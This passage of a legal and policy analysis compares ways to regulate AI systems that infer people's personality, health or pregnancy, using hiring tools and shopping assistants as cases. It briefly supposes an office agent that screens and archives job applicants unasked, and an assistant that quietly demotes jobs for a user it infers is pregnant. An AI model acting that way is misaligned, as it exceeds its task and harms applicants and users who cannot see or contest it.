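where a is the model's accuracy and c is the accuracy of guessing at random. A model that guesses sex correctly 85% of the time, where chance gives 50%, would score 0.70. The same accuracy on place of birth, where chance is close to zero, would score almost 0.85.

The threshold is hard to set. If it is low enough to include the models of 2023, it will cover almost every competent language model on the market, including one that a company uses only to translate recipes. A developer could not easily avoid this by removing the model's ability to make such inferences, because that ability consists largely of ordinary knowledge. A model that can explain to a tourist what a hook turn is already knows enough to guess that a writer who mentions one is in Melbourne. Schuett would consider a definition that covers so many harmless cases a poor one. Horiuchi's proposed trigger avoids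 the problem by excluding general technical capability.

A threshold high enough to cover only models that judge personality accurately would probably exclude one with correlations of around .29, even though many applicants would lose the job because of its errors. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities make sense where a weak model is safe, as with designing weapons, but an employer can do harm by trusting a weak profiling model.

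It is also unclear whether the test should measure the model alone or the model with its tools. The agent in *Profiling for Pennies* depends on search tools and on software that filters and cross-checks what it finds. Without these, the same model could not look up anything missing from its training data. A developer might therefore report a low score that a customer could raise by connecting the model to a search engine.

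### Testing duties for developers

Capability may be a reasonable test of who should investigate the risk of profiling, even if it is a poor test of who profiles people. The developer of a large model can run thousands of trials before release and inspect the model's internal activity, and all of its customers can use the results. An employer who reaches the model through a website can do little of this testing.

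Chatbot users cannot be expected to judge the risk themselves. Wang and colleagues showed 240 Americans short texts from SynthPAI and asked which attributes a model could infer from them. The participants did only slightly better than chance. After learning the answer, they tried to rewrite the text to prevent the inference and succeeded in 28% of cases. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least effective, since different words can give the same clue. ChatGPT's rewrites worked more often, which suggests that developers could protect users as well as inform them.

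SB 53's existing structure could accommodate such duties. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. Developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. A legislature could add profiling to what developers must test and disclose. The report for each model might give the model's accuracy in inferring each attribute, with and without search tools, and how often the model refuses a direct request to infer someone's religion or health. The EU might not need an amendment, because systemic risk already includes effects on fundamental rights and the code of practice could name profiling explicitly.

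These duties would give a regulator a better idea of which inferences to look for in system (d). Finding out whether the agent acted on such an inference when it ranked a particular applicant would still require testing the system in use. The duties would not help with system (b), because its supplier has no general-purpose model to test.

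## What are the strongest arguments for and against an inference trigger?

The basic argument for an inference trigger is that it applies whatever technology is used. An employer can reject an applicant as emotionally unstable using a headband, a language model, or a regression far too small to reach any compute threshold, and a rule that depends on the conclusion would cover all three. Scholars have developed this argument in several directions. Some of them see inference as the source of the harm but would attach the legal duty to something else.

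### A right to reasonable inferences

The most detailed proposal is Wachter and Mittelstadt's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), which argues that EU law gives people some control over the data that go into an evaluation but very little over the evaluation itself. In *YS* and *Nowak*, the Court of Justice left it to other areas of law to settle whether an assessment is correct. Where those areas set no standard for what a company may conclude about someone, a person who contests a score has no rule to cite.

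Their trigger is a "high-risk inference" drawn through big data analytics. An inference is high-risk if it meets either of two conditions:

- It invades someone's privacy or damages their reputation, or is very likely to do so.
- It is hard to verify, because it is a prediction or an opinion, and someone uses it for an important decision.

An "important" decision is one with legal or similarly significant effects, as in Article 22 of the GDPR, but it need not be fully automated. Wachter and Mittelstadt leave open whether a law should require both conditions, but suspect this would set the threshold too high.

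Before using such inferences at scale, an organisation would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. Because this applies only to use at scale, companies could experiment first. An employer with system (c) would have to explain why a cover letter is a fair basis for judging temperament and why temperament matters for the job. It would struggle to show reliability, because language models' personality estimates have matched people's own reports only weakly.

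People could then contest the inference itself as well as the decision. Wachter and Mittelstadt distinguish a claim that someone can check, such as "Jessie is a homeowner", from a prediction, such as "Jade will default on a loan in the next five years". Jessie can prove the company wrong and expect a correction, whereas Jade can only argue that the data were irrelevant or incomplete and supply more, and the company may still keep its prediction. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept this because they do not want to take the decision away from the company. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from requiring companies to justify their inferences in advance, which they want to make a legal obligation.

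Germany had a similar rule for credit scoring, which is no longer in force. From 2010 its data protection law required scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and it did not let lenders predict someone's behaviour from their address alone.

### Character, future outcomes and trained models

Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, propose a narrower trigger with a harsher consequence. Physiognomy is the discredited practice of reading character from appearance. Stark and Hutson's definition covers software that uses people's physical or behavioural characteristics to infer or rank their body composition, protected class status, perceived character, capabilities or future social outcomes. The trigger therefore depends on both what the software infers and what it infers it from. They want lawmakers to declare the practice unfair and deceptive in itself, prohibit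 it through biometric privacy laws, and keep it out of places open to the public. System (a) clearly falls under their definition because it judges character from faces, but system (c) does so only if someone's writing counts as a behavioural characteristic.

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues criticize the use of machine learning to predict future outcomes for individuals in order to make decisions about them, which they call "predictive optimization". One example is COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and other documents and identified seven flaws that recur across such systems and that better technology rarely fixes. One is that the outcome a system predicts often differs from the one that matters. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but the training data record who was arrested.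 The paper would treat every use as illegitimate unless the developer can justify how it avoids the flaws, and it offers 27 questions for testing such a justification.

This trigger requires machine learning, a prediction of a future outcome and a decision about an individual. It would cover system (b) if the statistician had fitted the weights to predict who would resign within a year. It would not cover a regression that only estimates how emotionally stable someone is now, or a manager's handwritten rule about who is likely to resign.

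Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would apply the law earlier, when a company builds or reuses a model. A company that has trained a model to predict illness from shopping habits can apply it to anyone whose shopping data it obtains, so it has power over those people before it infers anything about them. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) gives the example of patients who agree to the use of their records in clinical research. Someone could later use the anonymised records, or a model trained on them, to set insurance prices or screen job applicants. Their *KI Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle* (2024) proposes that developers be required to state a model's purposes in advance, and that these be compatible with the purposes for which the training data were collected. The limit would apply throughout the model's life. The legal trigger would be the model's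 purpose, although the reason for regulating it is what the model could infer.

*Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (Solow-Niederman, 2022) also moves the duty away from the individual inference. Privacy law relies on people controlling their own data, but nobody can foresee which harmless-looking details will prove revealing. A company can also find patterns in many people's data and apply them to someone who was never in the dataset. Solow-Niederman would therefore regulate the relationships among the organisations that collect data, those that process it and the people affected.

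Clearview AI, for example, copied photographs from sites such as Facebook to train a facial recognition service for the police, without having any dealings with the people in them. According to Ohm's review on Jotwell, Solow-Niederman suggests that regulators could act against platforms that prohibit such copying but fail to detect or stop it, and could more closely examine mergers that give a company more computing power for analysing data.

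### Assistants need to infer things

The obvious objection to any of the broader triggers is that useful software constantly infers things about people. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks a chatbot to help her write to her manager for sick leave. The chatbot could use this request to infer her role at work, how she gets on with her manager and something about her health. Some of these inferences improve the email, because a good draft depends on how formal the relationship is. If each inference required a written justification, nobody could offer the service.

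Nannini finds a form of this problem in the AI Act, which never exempts a system on its high-risk list if the system profiles people. In the "profiling paradox" Nannini describes, the clause treats processing data as equivalent to influencing people and imposes the same duties on helpful personalisation as on harmful manipulation. It also gives companies a reason to prefer opaque systems that avoid profiling over transparent, personalised ones.

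Nannini's comparison of a music service with a credit scorer overstates the problem, since music recommendation is not on Annex III's list of high-risk uses. The paradox is real, though, for systems that are listed. The list includes software that evaluates what students have learned, even if only to steer their learning. A mathematics app that detects a pupil's trouble with fractions and offers more exercises could therefore be high-risk, like software that decides which pupils a school admits.

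As an alternative, Nannini proposes a test of "graduated influence" with four factors: how much weight the output has in a decision, whether the person can reverse the outcome, how transparent the system is, and how much choice the user keeps. The mathematics app does well on all four if it explains its suggestion and lets the pupil pick another exercise. The admissions software does badly on at least the first two. Nannini hopes that courts will read this test into the Act's phrase "significant risk", but that would be difficult. The profiling clause applies whatever the level of risk, so the four factors make more sense as advice to legislators.

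The objection is strongest against a rule that covers every inference. Wachter and Mittelstadt's condition about important decisions does not cover Alice's chatbot, but their other condition may, because an inference about her health could invade her privacy even if the chatbot uses it only to improve an email. They would weigh the damage to privacy against the benefit, and would not leave that judgment to the company alone. An outside body could realistically assess types of inference, but not each one that a chatbot draws in millions of conversations.

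### Can anyone infer everything from everything?

Many of the rules described so far list sensitive categories, such as health, religion and sexual orientation. Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, considers this approach a dead end. He argues that the categories are arbitrary, that their borders are blurred, and that companies can easily use ordinary data as a proxy for sensitive data. Machine learning worsens the problem because it can draw sensitive inferences from most ordinary data. If the law protects all data that support such inferences, nearly all personal data become sensitive and most organisations are breaking the law. Solove would instead make protection proportionate to the harm and risk of collecting, using or sharing the data.

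Aggarwal (2024) similarly suggests focusing on harmful uses, but for different reasons. An inference can harm someone's privacy in itself, but it can also bring benefits that nobody can predict when a company draws it. A law that prevents the harm may also prevent the benefits. Aggarwal accepts that focusing on harmful uses may suit some sectors better than others.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, reply that critics like Solove too readily believe AI developers' claims. "Privacy nihilism" is their name for giving up on categories of data because AI can supposedly infer "everything from everything". They argue that many claims about what AI can infer rest on "conceptual overfitting", which means forcing a complicated concept to fit convenient data. For example, an employer who wants to know about applicants' emotional stability has plenty of cover letters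 but few records of how applicants behave under strain. A developer could train a model to reproduce recruiters' impressions of the letters and present its output as a measure of emotional stability. The model might score well in tests because the tests would use the same impressions.

How far each side is right depends on the attribute being inferred. Models' accuracy on age and location supports Solove, while their weak results on personality support Engelmann and Nissenbaum, although someone can still lose a job because of a poor model. Engelmann and Nissenbaum also agree with Solove that the type of data is not enough on its own to decide how to regulate it. They favour contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information should be judged by its type, the people or organisations involved and its purpose.

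Solove's argument is weaker against an inference trigger than against a law that protects all data that *could* reveal a person's religion, which is how the Court of Justice reads Article 9 of the GDPR. A rule against *inferring* someone's religion would not expand to cover all such data. Even if every shopping list could reveal religion, a supermarket that used the lists only to restock its shelves would comply. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept much of the same criticism of data categories and propose regulating the inferences, whatever data they are drawn from.

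A law based on harm would still need some categories, because the danger of an employer guessing something about a worker depends partly on whether the guess concerns pregnancy or a favourite football team. A regulator who had to prove harm in each case might also act too late, because job applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. Legislators could avoid this delay by deciding in advance which uses of which inferences are too risky, but such a law would closely resemble an inference trigger limited to certain uses.

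### Age checks and bias tests

Some laws require companies to determine the same attributes that a ban would stop them from inferring. In the United Kingdom, for example, pornography sites must keep children out, and the regulator Ofcom accepts facial age estimation as one method of checking age. The software infers a visitor's age from biometric data, in this case an image of their face. The usual alternative is an identity document, which is more accurate but also gives the checker a name and an exact date of birth. A ban on inferring age could therefore make people disclose more about themselves.

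The EU's Digital Services Act bans profiling-based advertising to minors. The ban depends on what the platform knows, yet the Act does not oblige platforms to process extra data to find out who is a minor. This avoids a duty to infer, but a platform that does less to identify minors may have fewer duties.

Bias testing raises a similar conflict. To find out whether a lender charges Black borrowers more, an auditor needs to know which borrowers are Black. American law generally bars lenders from asking about race when people apply for consumer loans other than mortgages. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, therefore used a method that estimates race from a borrower's surname and address:

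P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Here the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose that 70% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 30% to group B, and that a member of group B is five times as likely as a member of group A to live in the borrower's area. The probability that the borrower belongs to group A is then

0.7 × 1 / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5) ≈ 0.32.

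The auditor can count this borrower as 0.32 of a person in group A and 0.68 of a person in group B when comparing average interest rates. The auditor doesn't have to decide which group the borrower belongs to, and the result describes the lender. But the calculation still produces an inference about an identifiable person's race, so a ban without exceptions would prohibit it.

An exception could separate these cases from the ones a ban is meant to stop. An age check needs one conclusion, such as "over 18", for one purpose, and the company can delete the image afterwards. An auditor needs estimates of race to run a test and doesn't use them to set anyone's interest rate. The AI Act's exception for correcting bias in high-risk systems takes this approach. Asking people can also sometimes replace inference. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and does not accept inferred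 race or sex in them, so auditors depend on applicants' own answers, but many applicants leave those questions blank.

Whether these inferences are acceptable depends on what someone does with them. If legislators forbid inferring race, they need to write an exception for every legitimate purpose they can think of, such as auditing. They would not need an exception for auditors if they only forbade lenders to use inferred race in setting prices.

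### False inferences and free speech

A ban on inference can leave a false belief in place. Suppose a bank refuses everyone without a credit history because it assumes they are unreliable. If the bank could infer reliability from rent payments, it would lend to some of them. A broad ban on predicting financial behaviour would prevent that inference but still allow the blanket refusal, which requires no prediction about the individual. This is a reason to ban only particular conclusions, or particular uses of them, and to let people supply evidence that corrects false ones.

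An inference trigger should cover inaccurate inferences as well as accurate ones. Limiting it to accurate ones might seem logical if the purpose is to keep secrets, since a wrong guess reveals nothing, but the limit would exempt the companies with the least accurate models. It would also force a job applicant wrongly judged to be ill to prove that the employer was right before the law offered any protection.

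In the United States, a ban must also survive the First Amendment's protection of speech. The leading case is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont pharmacies sold records of what each doctor prescribed, and data companies analysed them so that drug makers could tailor their sales pitches. Vermont prohibited the sale and use of these records for marketing without the doctor's consent. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it singled out marketing and marketers while letting others use the same information. The Court also stated that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech", but it did not need to decide whether the prescription records were speech.

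A company could argue from *Sorrell* that a conclusion about a person is information that it has created. Courts have nevertheless upheld restrictions on commercial judgements about individuals:

- *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985) concerned a credit report that wrongly told five subscribers that a building company had filed for bankruptcy. An employee had attributed a former worker's bankruptcy to the company. The Supreme Court allowed damages under a less demanding standard than it applies to speech on public matters.
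- In *Trans Union v. FTC* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld limits on selling marketing lists compiled from people's credit records.
- In *ACLU v. Clearview AI* (2021), an Illinois trial court accepted that making faceprints from public photographs has some First Amendment protection, but held that the state could still require consent.

These cases concerned publishing, selling or collecting information. A law that barred a company from reaching a conclusion, even if the company kept it to itself, would raise a harder question because it comes closer to regulating thought. A broad ban would also hinder research. Ohm notes on Jotwell that an inference can be a harm but can also be science, and Solow-Niederman leaves part of that distinction to later work.

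*Sorrell* also complicates pairing an inference with a use, since Vermont lost because it had restricted one use. But the judgment distinguishes rules that restrict speech from rules that regulate conduct and only incidentally affect speech. Its example is a ban on race-based hiring, which may require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. A law against rejecting applicants because of an inferred illness regulates hiring, so it should be easier to defend than a law against inferring illness or against using such inferences in advertisements.

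### Which inferences people object to

Monteiro and colleagues provide some evidence on whether people mind the inference itself or what is done with it. In a study from May 2026, 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States gave a research tool their chat histories. The tool extracted facts from their messages, drew inferences from the facts and linked each inference to the messages behind it. Each participant chose six inferences that stood out to them, and the tool added those it rated most sensitive in each of six categories. Participants rated 215 inferences in all, on scales from 1 to 5.

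The participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was about 4, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them (average comfort 1.74) than with intrusive inferences they expected (3.17).

Participants were also uncomfortable more often with inferences they considered inaccurate. They were uncomfortable with 22 of the 34 inferences they rated low for accuracy (about two thirds), but only 15 of the 166 they rated as accurate (9%). The tool had treated details from a job description that one participant pasted in as facts about that participant, and had inferred a habit from another's single request. The accurate but unwelcome inferences concerned matters such as gender identity and unpublished research. A person can ask a company to correct a false inference, as Wachter and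 Mittelstadt propose, but the useful remedy for a true one is to restrict who sees it.

The largest difference in the ratings of acceptable uses depended on who would use the inference and for what:

| Who would use it, and for what | All inferences | About interests | About relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers, to target ads | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
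| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

Participants were more comfortable with the platform using inferences about their relationships than with advertisers using inferences about their interests, even though they guarded relationships most and interests least. A rule based only on category would rank these two uses in the wrong order. Monteiro and colleagues conclude that bans on whole categories would restrict too much, because views also varied widely within each category.

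Participants' comfort also depended on why someone had shared the original information. One participant had asked for ideas for an acting class and objected when the tool recorded acting as a personal interest. Others objected to conclusions drawn from coursework or from messages typed by someone else on a shared account.

The sample was small, young and familiar with AI. The survey paired each recipient with only one use, so its results don't distinguish objections to advertisers from objections to advertising. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, and ChatGPT may draw different ones. No one lost a job or a loan because of the inferences, and people may be comfortable with an inference when they have never faced its consequences. Even so, the results fit rules that restrict an inference for a particular recipient and purpose, such as a ban on advertisers using inferred health problems,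 better than rules that forbid the inference everywhere.

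## Which triggers survive general-purpose models and agents?

A rule that restricts an inference for a particular recipient and purpose works only if someone can identify both. That was fairly easy when a bank deciding on a loan bought a credit score from an agency. General-purpose models and agents make it harder.

One model now serves countless purposes, so nobody can tell what it is for by examining it.

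Any user can also request an inference with a prompt. A manager who wanted to predict which employees would resign once needed a supplier, data on past employees and a budget, all of which left records. Today the manager can paste the team's emails into a chatbot and ask who is likely to leave.

Agents keep a memory of their users and act on it without producing a score. An assistant that infers that a user is pregnant may start suggesting different products.

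### What a general-purpose system is for

Because a system can serve many purposes, the AI Act relies on the system's "intended purpose", the use its provider intends, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III, so the provider has to decide whether the system is high-risk before anyone uses it.

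Many chatbots have no particular purpose in this sense. Under the draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a system counts as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as suitable for all kinds of tasks and does not consistently exclude the high-risk ones, especially where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. A chatbot advertised as an assistant "for any job" could be a high-risk recruitment system even if its developer never thought about recruitment. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a very significant expansion of the high-risk rules, which could then cover companies that provide or use chatbots and agents.

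A developer can avoid that result by excluding high-risk uses, but the exclusion must be clear, concrete and consistent across all of its materials. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough. For example, the exclusion fails if the terms forbid ranking job applicants but the sales page shows a recruiter doing so.

Foreseeability has opposite effects depending on those materials. If they don't mention hiring, recruiters' predictable use of the chatbot helps make hiring part of its intended purpose. If they clearly exclude hiring, the same use becomes "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act places outside the intended purpose. The chatbot could then apparently avoid being high-risk even if its developer knows that thousands of recruiters use it to rank applicants.

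The guidelines are not binding. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

### When a customer changes the purpose

Article 25 of the Act (amended text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page) covers customers who use a system for something its provider excluded. If an organisation changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, the organisation becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. These are much heavier than the duties of a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that only uses a system in its work.

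CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) illustrates the rule with a case close to system (c). (CERRE is a think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.) A company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the chat system's purpose, even though it did not alter the system itself.

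Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not settle who is responsible for a model that someone else has modified. The Commission's one-third compute test therefore determines responsibility for the underlying model, but an employer whose fine-tuning falls far below that threshold can still become the provider of a high-risk hiring system.

An employer's position under Article 25 also depends on the developer's documents. Suppose an employer types the prompt for system (c) into an ordinary chatbot. If the developer consistently excluded hiring, the employer has changed the chatbot's purpose and becomes a provider. If the developer's materials left hiring open, the chatbot was already high-risk under the draft guidelines, so the employer is only a deployer, even with the same prompt and cover letters.

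The exclusion also reduces the help the employer gets. Normally the original provider must give the new one technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. It owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to become a high-risk one. The employer then has a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them. Article 25(4) may help, because it requires anyone who supplies a model or system for use in a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and access they will provide, and it makes no exception for suppliers who have forbidden high-risk uses. But a developer that has forbidden the use has little reason to sign such an agreement.

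### Uses that nobody planned

Most companies that buy a chatbot don't build a recruiting tool with it. In another of CERRE's cases, a company gives a general assistant to all its employees, including those in human resources. The HR staff still rank applicants themselves, but some use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills and experience. CERRE considers it unclear whether this makes the company a provider.

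The European Commission's draft guidelines treat converting files or sorting degrees into standard categories as preparatory work, but they classify suitability scores, and competence profiles that affect who gets onto a shortlist, as high-risk. An evaluation counts if it "appreciably influences" the decision, even if a human makes the final choice. A summary that lists each applicant's previous jobs is therefore probably not high-risk, while an answer to "who looks most reliable?" is an evaluation.

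But these distinctions concern what a provider intends a system to do. A recruiter who asks the company's assistant an improvised question has not clearly changed its intended purpose. If one such prompt were enough to change it, many companies would become providers without noticing, which CERRE thinks would conflict with the Act's aim of matching duties to risks. If it were not enough, employers could get the same evaluations as from system (c) without ever setting up a formal tool. These rules do not cover a private person who asks a chatbot whether a new partner seems depressed, because the Act does not count personal, non-professional users as deployers.

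Agents make intention even harder to identify. The Commission's draft considers an agent's linked actions together only if they jointly serve an *intended* high-risk purpose. That works for system (d), because the employer asked for a shortlist. But suppose a manager tells an office agent to keep an overfull inbox under control. The agent answers some job applicants at once and archives others it expects the manager to reject. It is now screening applicants, although the manager never asked it to and the developer never advertised it for that purpose.

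CERRE concludes that Article 25 is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the article and could use them to specify who is responsible then. One possible answer is that the manager's company should have noticed what the agent was doing. That would be reasonable if the agent kept a readable log, though the log would show whom it archived but perhaps not why.

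### An agent's memory as a profile

Many assistants store their memory as ordinary text. After a conversation, a model writes a summary, and when the user returns, the software gives the model the earlier summaries to read. Darapaneni and colleagues treat "remembered" as a separate state of information.

Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, studied how such a record grows. They created 300 simulated users, each with 24 attributes taken from American census data, including age, income, citizenship and disability. A language model played each user through 80 conversations with an assistant that ran on one of four other models. The software wrote and kept summaries of the conversations in both versions of the experiment, but the assistant could read the earlier summaries in only one. A model then tried to infer the user's attributes from the whole record.

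The assistants with memory gave better answers than those without, but in later conversations their records also revealed more about the users, and the gap generally grew. This happened because of what the assistants said. In one simulation, a user mentioned changing shifts. In a later conversation the assistant assumed the user did shift work, the user accepted this and added a detail, and the next summary recorded that too. About 38% of responses with memory similarly carried over something from an earlier conversation. Users stated exact attributes in about 21% of their opening messages with either kind of assistant, but in later messages they did so 18.5% of the time with memory and 12.1% without.

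To correct a wrong entry, the simulated users had to disclose the right answer. Declining to discuss a subject also revealed information, because users without health insurance declined to talk about it more often than insured ones, and a refusal shifted the model's next prediction towards "not covered". Exercising the right to have personal data corrected, which data protection law relies on, would therefore often reduce users' privacy further.

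An assistant that stores a note that its user is "probably pregnant" and uses it to choose products is profiling the user under the GDPR, and the note probably counts as personal information in California too. The note is much easier to find than a pattern in a model's activations, because the user can ask for a copy and a regulator can read it.

But the company doesn't need to store the conclusion. If the memory says only that the user asked about folic acid and stopped ordering wine, the model can infer that she is pregnant each time it reads the entry. Kaneko and colleagues found that summaries contained both clues like these and plain statements. They also contained the assistant's guesses that the user hadn't corrected, even though the instructions were to record only what the user had said. A company could therefore avoid a ban on storing certain conclusions without trying to.

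The most effective remedy in the experiment was a short instruction telling the assistant not to state or presuppose users' attributes. It reduced what the records revealed to about the level without memory and kept most of the improvement in the answers. Removing personal details from users' messages or from the stored summaries lost much more of that improvement. These results come mainly from simulated users, and pregnancy was not among the attributes. In a pilot with eight people, the model also inferred more new attributes about each of them when memory was on.

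### Six systems and five triggers

The employer's four systems can now be compared with two shopping assistants:

- Assistant (e) has a memory. Its user mentions feeling sick every morning, and it stores "probably pregnant". For months afterwards it suggests different products.
- Assistant (f) stores nothing between conversations. The same user mentions the same sickness and asks for a face cream. The assistant concludes that she is probably pregnant and leaves out creams with retinol, which doctors advise against during pregnancy. It does not mention the conclusion.

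This comparison uses a simple version of each trigger. The technique trigger covers systems based on machine learning, and the source trigger covers biometric or neural data. The compute trigger covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The use trigger covers systems that influence decisions in listed areas, such as hiring. The inference trigger covers systems that output, store or act on a conclusion about someone's personality or health.

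| System | Technique | Source | Compute | Use | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Facial expressions | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| (b) Questionnaire regression | Disputed | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| (c) Language model rates letters | Yes | No | Depends on the model | Yes | Yes |
| (d) Agent makes a shortlist | Yes | Only if it analyses faces or voices | Depends on the model | Yes | Unknown |
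| (e) Assistant with memory | Yes | No | Depends on the model | No | Yes |
| (f) Assistant without memory | Yes | No | Depends on the model | No | Yes, but it leaves no record |

The dispute about system (b) is over whether a fitted regression counts as AI. The employer often can't find out the facts behind the compute entries, because many developers do not publish how much computation they used. Even if the entry in that column were "yes", the duties would fall on the developer, and the employer would remain free to use the score.

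The use trigger clearly covers system (d). The European Commission's examples of high-risk recruitment systems include a tool that searches social media for suitable candidates and one that checks applicants' backgrounds and flags unexplained gaps in employment. The agent does something similar, so the rule applies whatever it concluded about the applicant.

Neither assistant meets the use trigger, because shopping advice is not on the Annex III list. Other use-based rules could still apply to (e). For example, if its suggestions are advertisements on an online platform, the DSA bans basing them on an inferred pregnancy.

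The last column depends on how broadly legislators define the inference. Horiuchi's trigger would not cover either assistant as described, because it is limited to mental characteristics and pregnancy is a physical condition. It would cover an assistant that inferred the user was anxious about being pregnant and acted on that inference. Horiuchi expressly includes systems that adapt immediately and keep no lasting output, so the lack of a record in (f) would not matter in principle.

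It would matter a great deal in practice. Horiuchi excludes ordinary personalisation based only on what people choose or visibly do. If the user in (f) had asked for a cream without retinol, she might have received the same list. Someone who saw only the list could not tell whether the assistant had followed her request or inferred that she was pregnant. In this example they could check the conversation for the request, but a longer conversation may contain dozens of remarks that could each explain the list.

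### How well each trigger holds up

The use trigger gives the same result for all four hiring systems, because the employer is still choosing someone for a job, whatever technology it uses. The inference trigger still applies when the employer switches from faces to questionnaires to letters, since each of those systems produces a stability score. It would also apply to an inference that the agent acted on, but without a score a regulator might be unable to prove that the agent had made the inference.

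| Trigger | Coverage of the six systems | False alarms | Ease of avoidance | Can anyone tell in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Five, with (b) disputed | Very many, such as spam filters | Hard, except for simple scores | Usually |
| Source | Normally only (a) | Some, such as phones that unlock by face | Easy: use text instead | Yes |
| Compute | Up to four | Many, such as translation | Easy: use a smaller model | The developer can, its customers often can't |
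| Use | The four hiring systems | Fairly few | Hard while there is a decision to make | Yes, if someone has stated the purpose |
| Inference | Five, and (d) if it acted on the inference | Few or many, depending on the list | Hard to escape, easy to hide | Yes, if someone asks for the inference |

Four of the six systems concern hiring, so the use trigger does better in this count than it would across everything that assistants do. The technique trigger covers nearly all of the systems, but only because nearly all current AI uses machine learning, so it hardly separates an employer's character test from a recipe translator. An employer could still avoid it by replacing the regression with weights that a manager chose by hand.

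The use trigger produces few false alarms partly because it has exceptions. The Commission's draft exempts software that only schedules interviews or checks whether a lawyer is a member of the bar. An inference trigger has no such natural limits. If it applied to any conclusion about health, it would cover assistant (f), whose unstated inference may have protected the user from an unsuitable cream.

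Companies need to know in advance whether a rule applies, because they must test a system, write documentation and inform people before using it. An employer that writes "rate this applicant's emotional stability" knows at once that an inference rule applies, but one that asks an agent for a shortlist does not know whether the agent will make such an inference, and may never find out. Fining the second employer would punish it for an inference it neither requested nor saw, unless the law also required it to check for one.

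The use trigger weakens where nobody makes an identifiable decision. Suppose assistant (e) also helps its user look for work. Because its stored memory includes that she is probably pregnant, it moves jobs with night shifts or frequent travel down her list, and she never scrolls far enough to see them. The Commission's draft excludes tools that rank vacancies for a jobseeker from the recruitment category because the jobseeker, not the employer, controls them. An employment agency's tool for matching candidates with vacancies would fall within the category. The woman might miss the same job either way, but no one has rejected her if her own assistant ranked the vacancies.

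Source and compute therefore work poorly as general triggers, though they may suit implants and the most powerful models respectively. Use and inference are the two worth building on. A use rule covers system (d) without requiring proof of what the agent concluded, while an inference rule covers the memory in (e) even if no decision is made. Neither reliably covers (f), because shopping advice is not a listed use and the conclusion disappears when the conversation ends.

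### Who should carry the duty?

A trigger also has to place the legal duty on someone who can fulfil it. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the supply chain into companies that develop foundation models, fine-tune them, integrate them into products or deploy them. It allocates duties by principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. Horiuchi uses similar criteria and adds that companies should not be able to contract out of their responsibility. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often more complicated than the Act's roles, and one company may have several roles.

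Each company involved in a stability score knows something the others don't. The model's developer can test what the model infers from text, record its limits and track its versions. The company that builds the hiring tool decides what "emotional stability" means, writes the prompt and sets the cut-off. The employer knows what the job involves and what happens to applicants with low scores. Horiuchi assigns duties along these lines, so the developer documents the model, the builder defines and explains the score, and the employer checks that the score is valid for its own applicants and lets them contest it. Good results in the developer's tests would not excuse the employer from its own check, because a model that is accurate in general can still be useless for predicting who will cope in a call centre.

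Two of CERRE's examples show why no single company can handle all of this. In one, the seller of a recruitment system replaces the underlying model with a newer version. The employer's screen looks the same, but the system's accuracy changes, and the new model may pick up hints about applicants that the old one missed. Whether the seller must have the system assessed again depends largely on whether the original assessment anticipated such updates. In the other, the employer adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off through settings the seller provides. This may change the risk to applicants even though no one has changed the code, and the seller may never find out.

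Developers can fairly object that they can't validate every use customers invent. Horiuchi accepts this, but would increase a developer's duties if it markets or supports the use, knows of a specific foreseeable deployment, or controls an important safeguard. The exception in Article 25 is harder to defend by this standard. A developer that forbids hiring in its terms has a good argument against having to certify its chatbot as a hiring system, but a much weaker one for withholding what it knows about the chatbot's failures from an employer that has become legally responsible for them, particularly if the developer can see that many customers use it for hiring.

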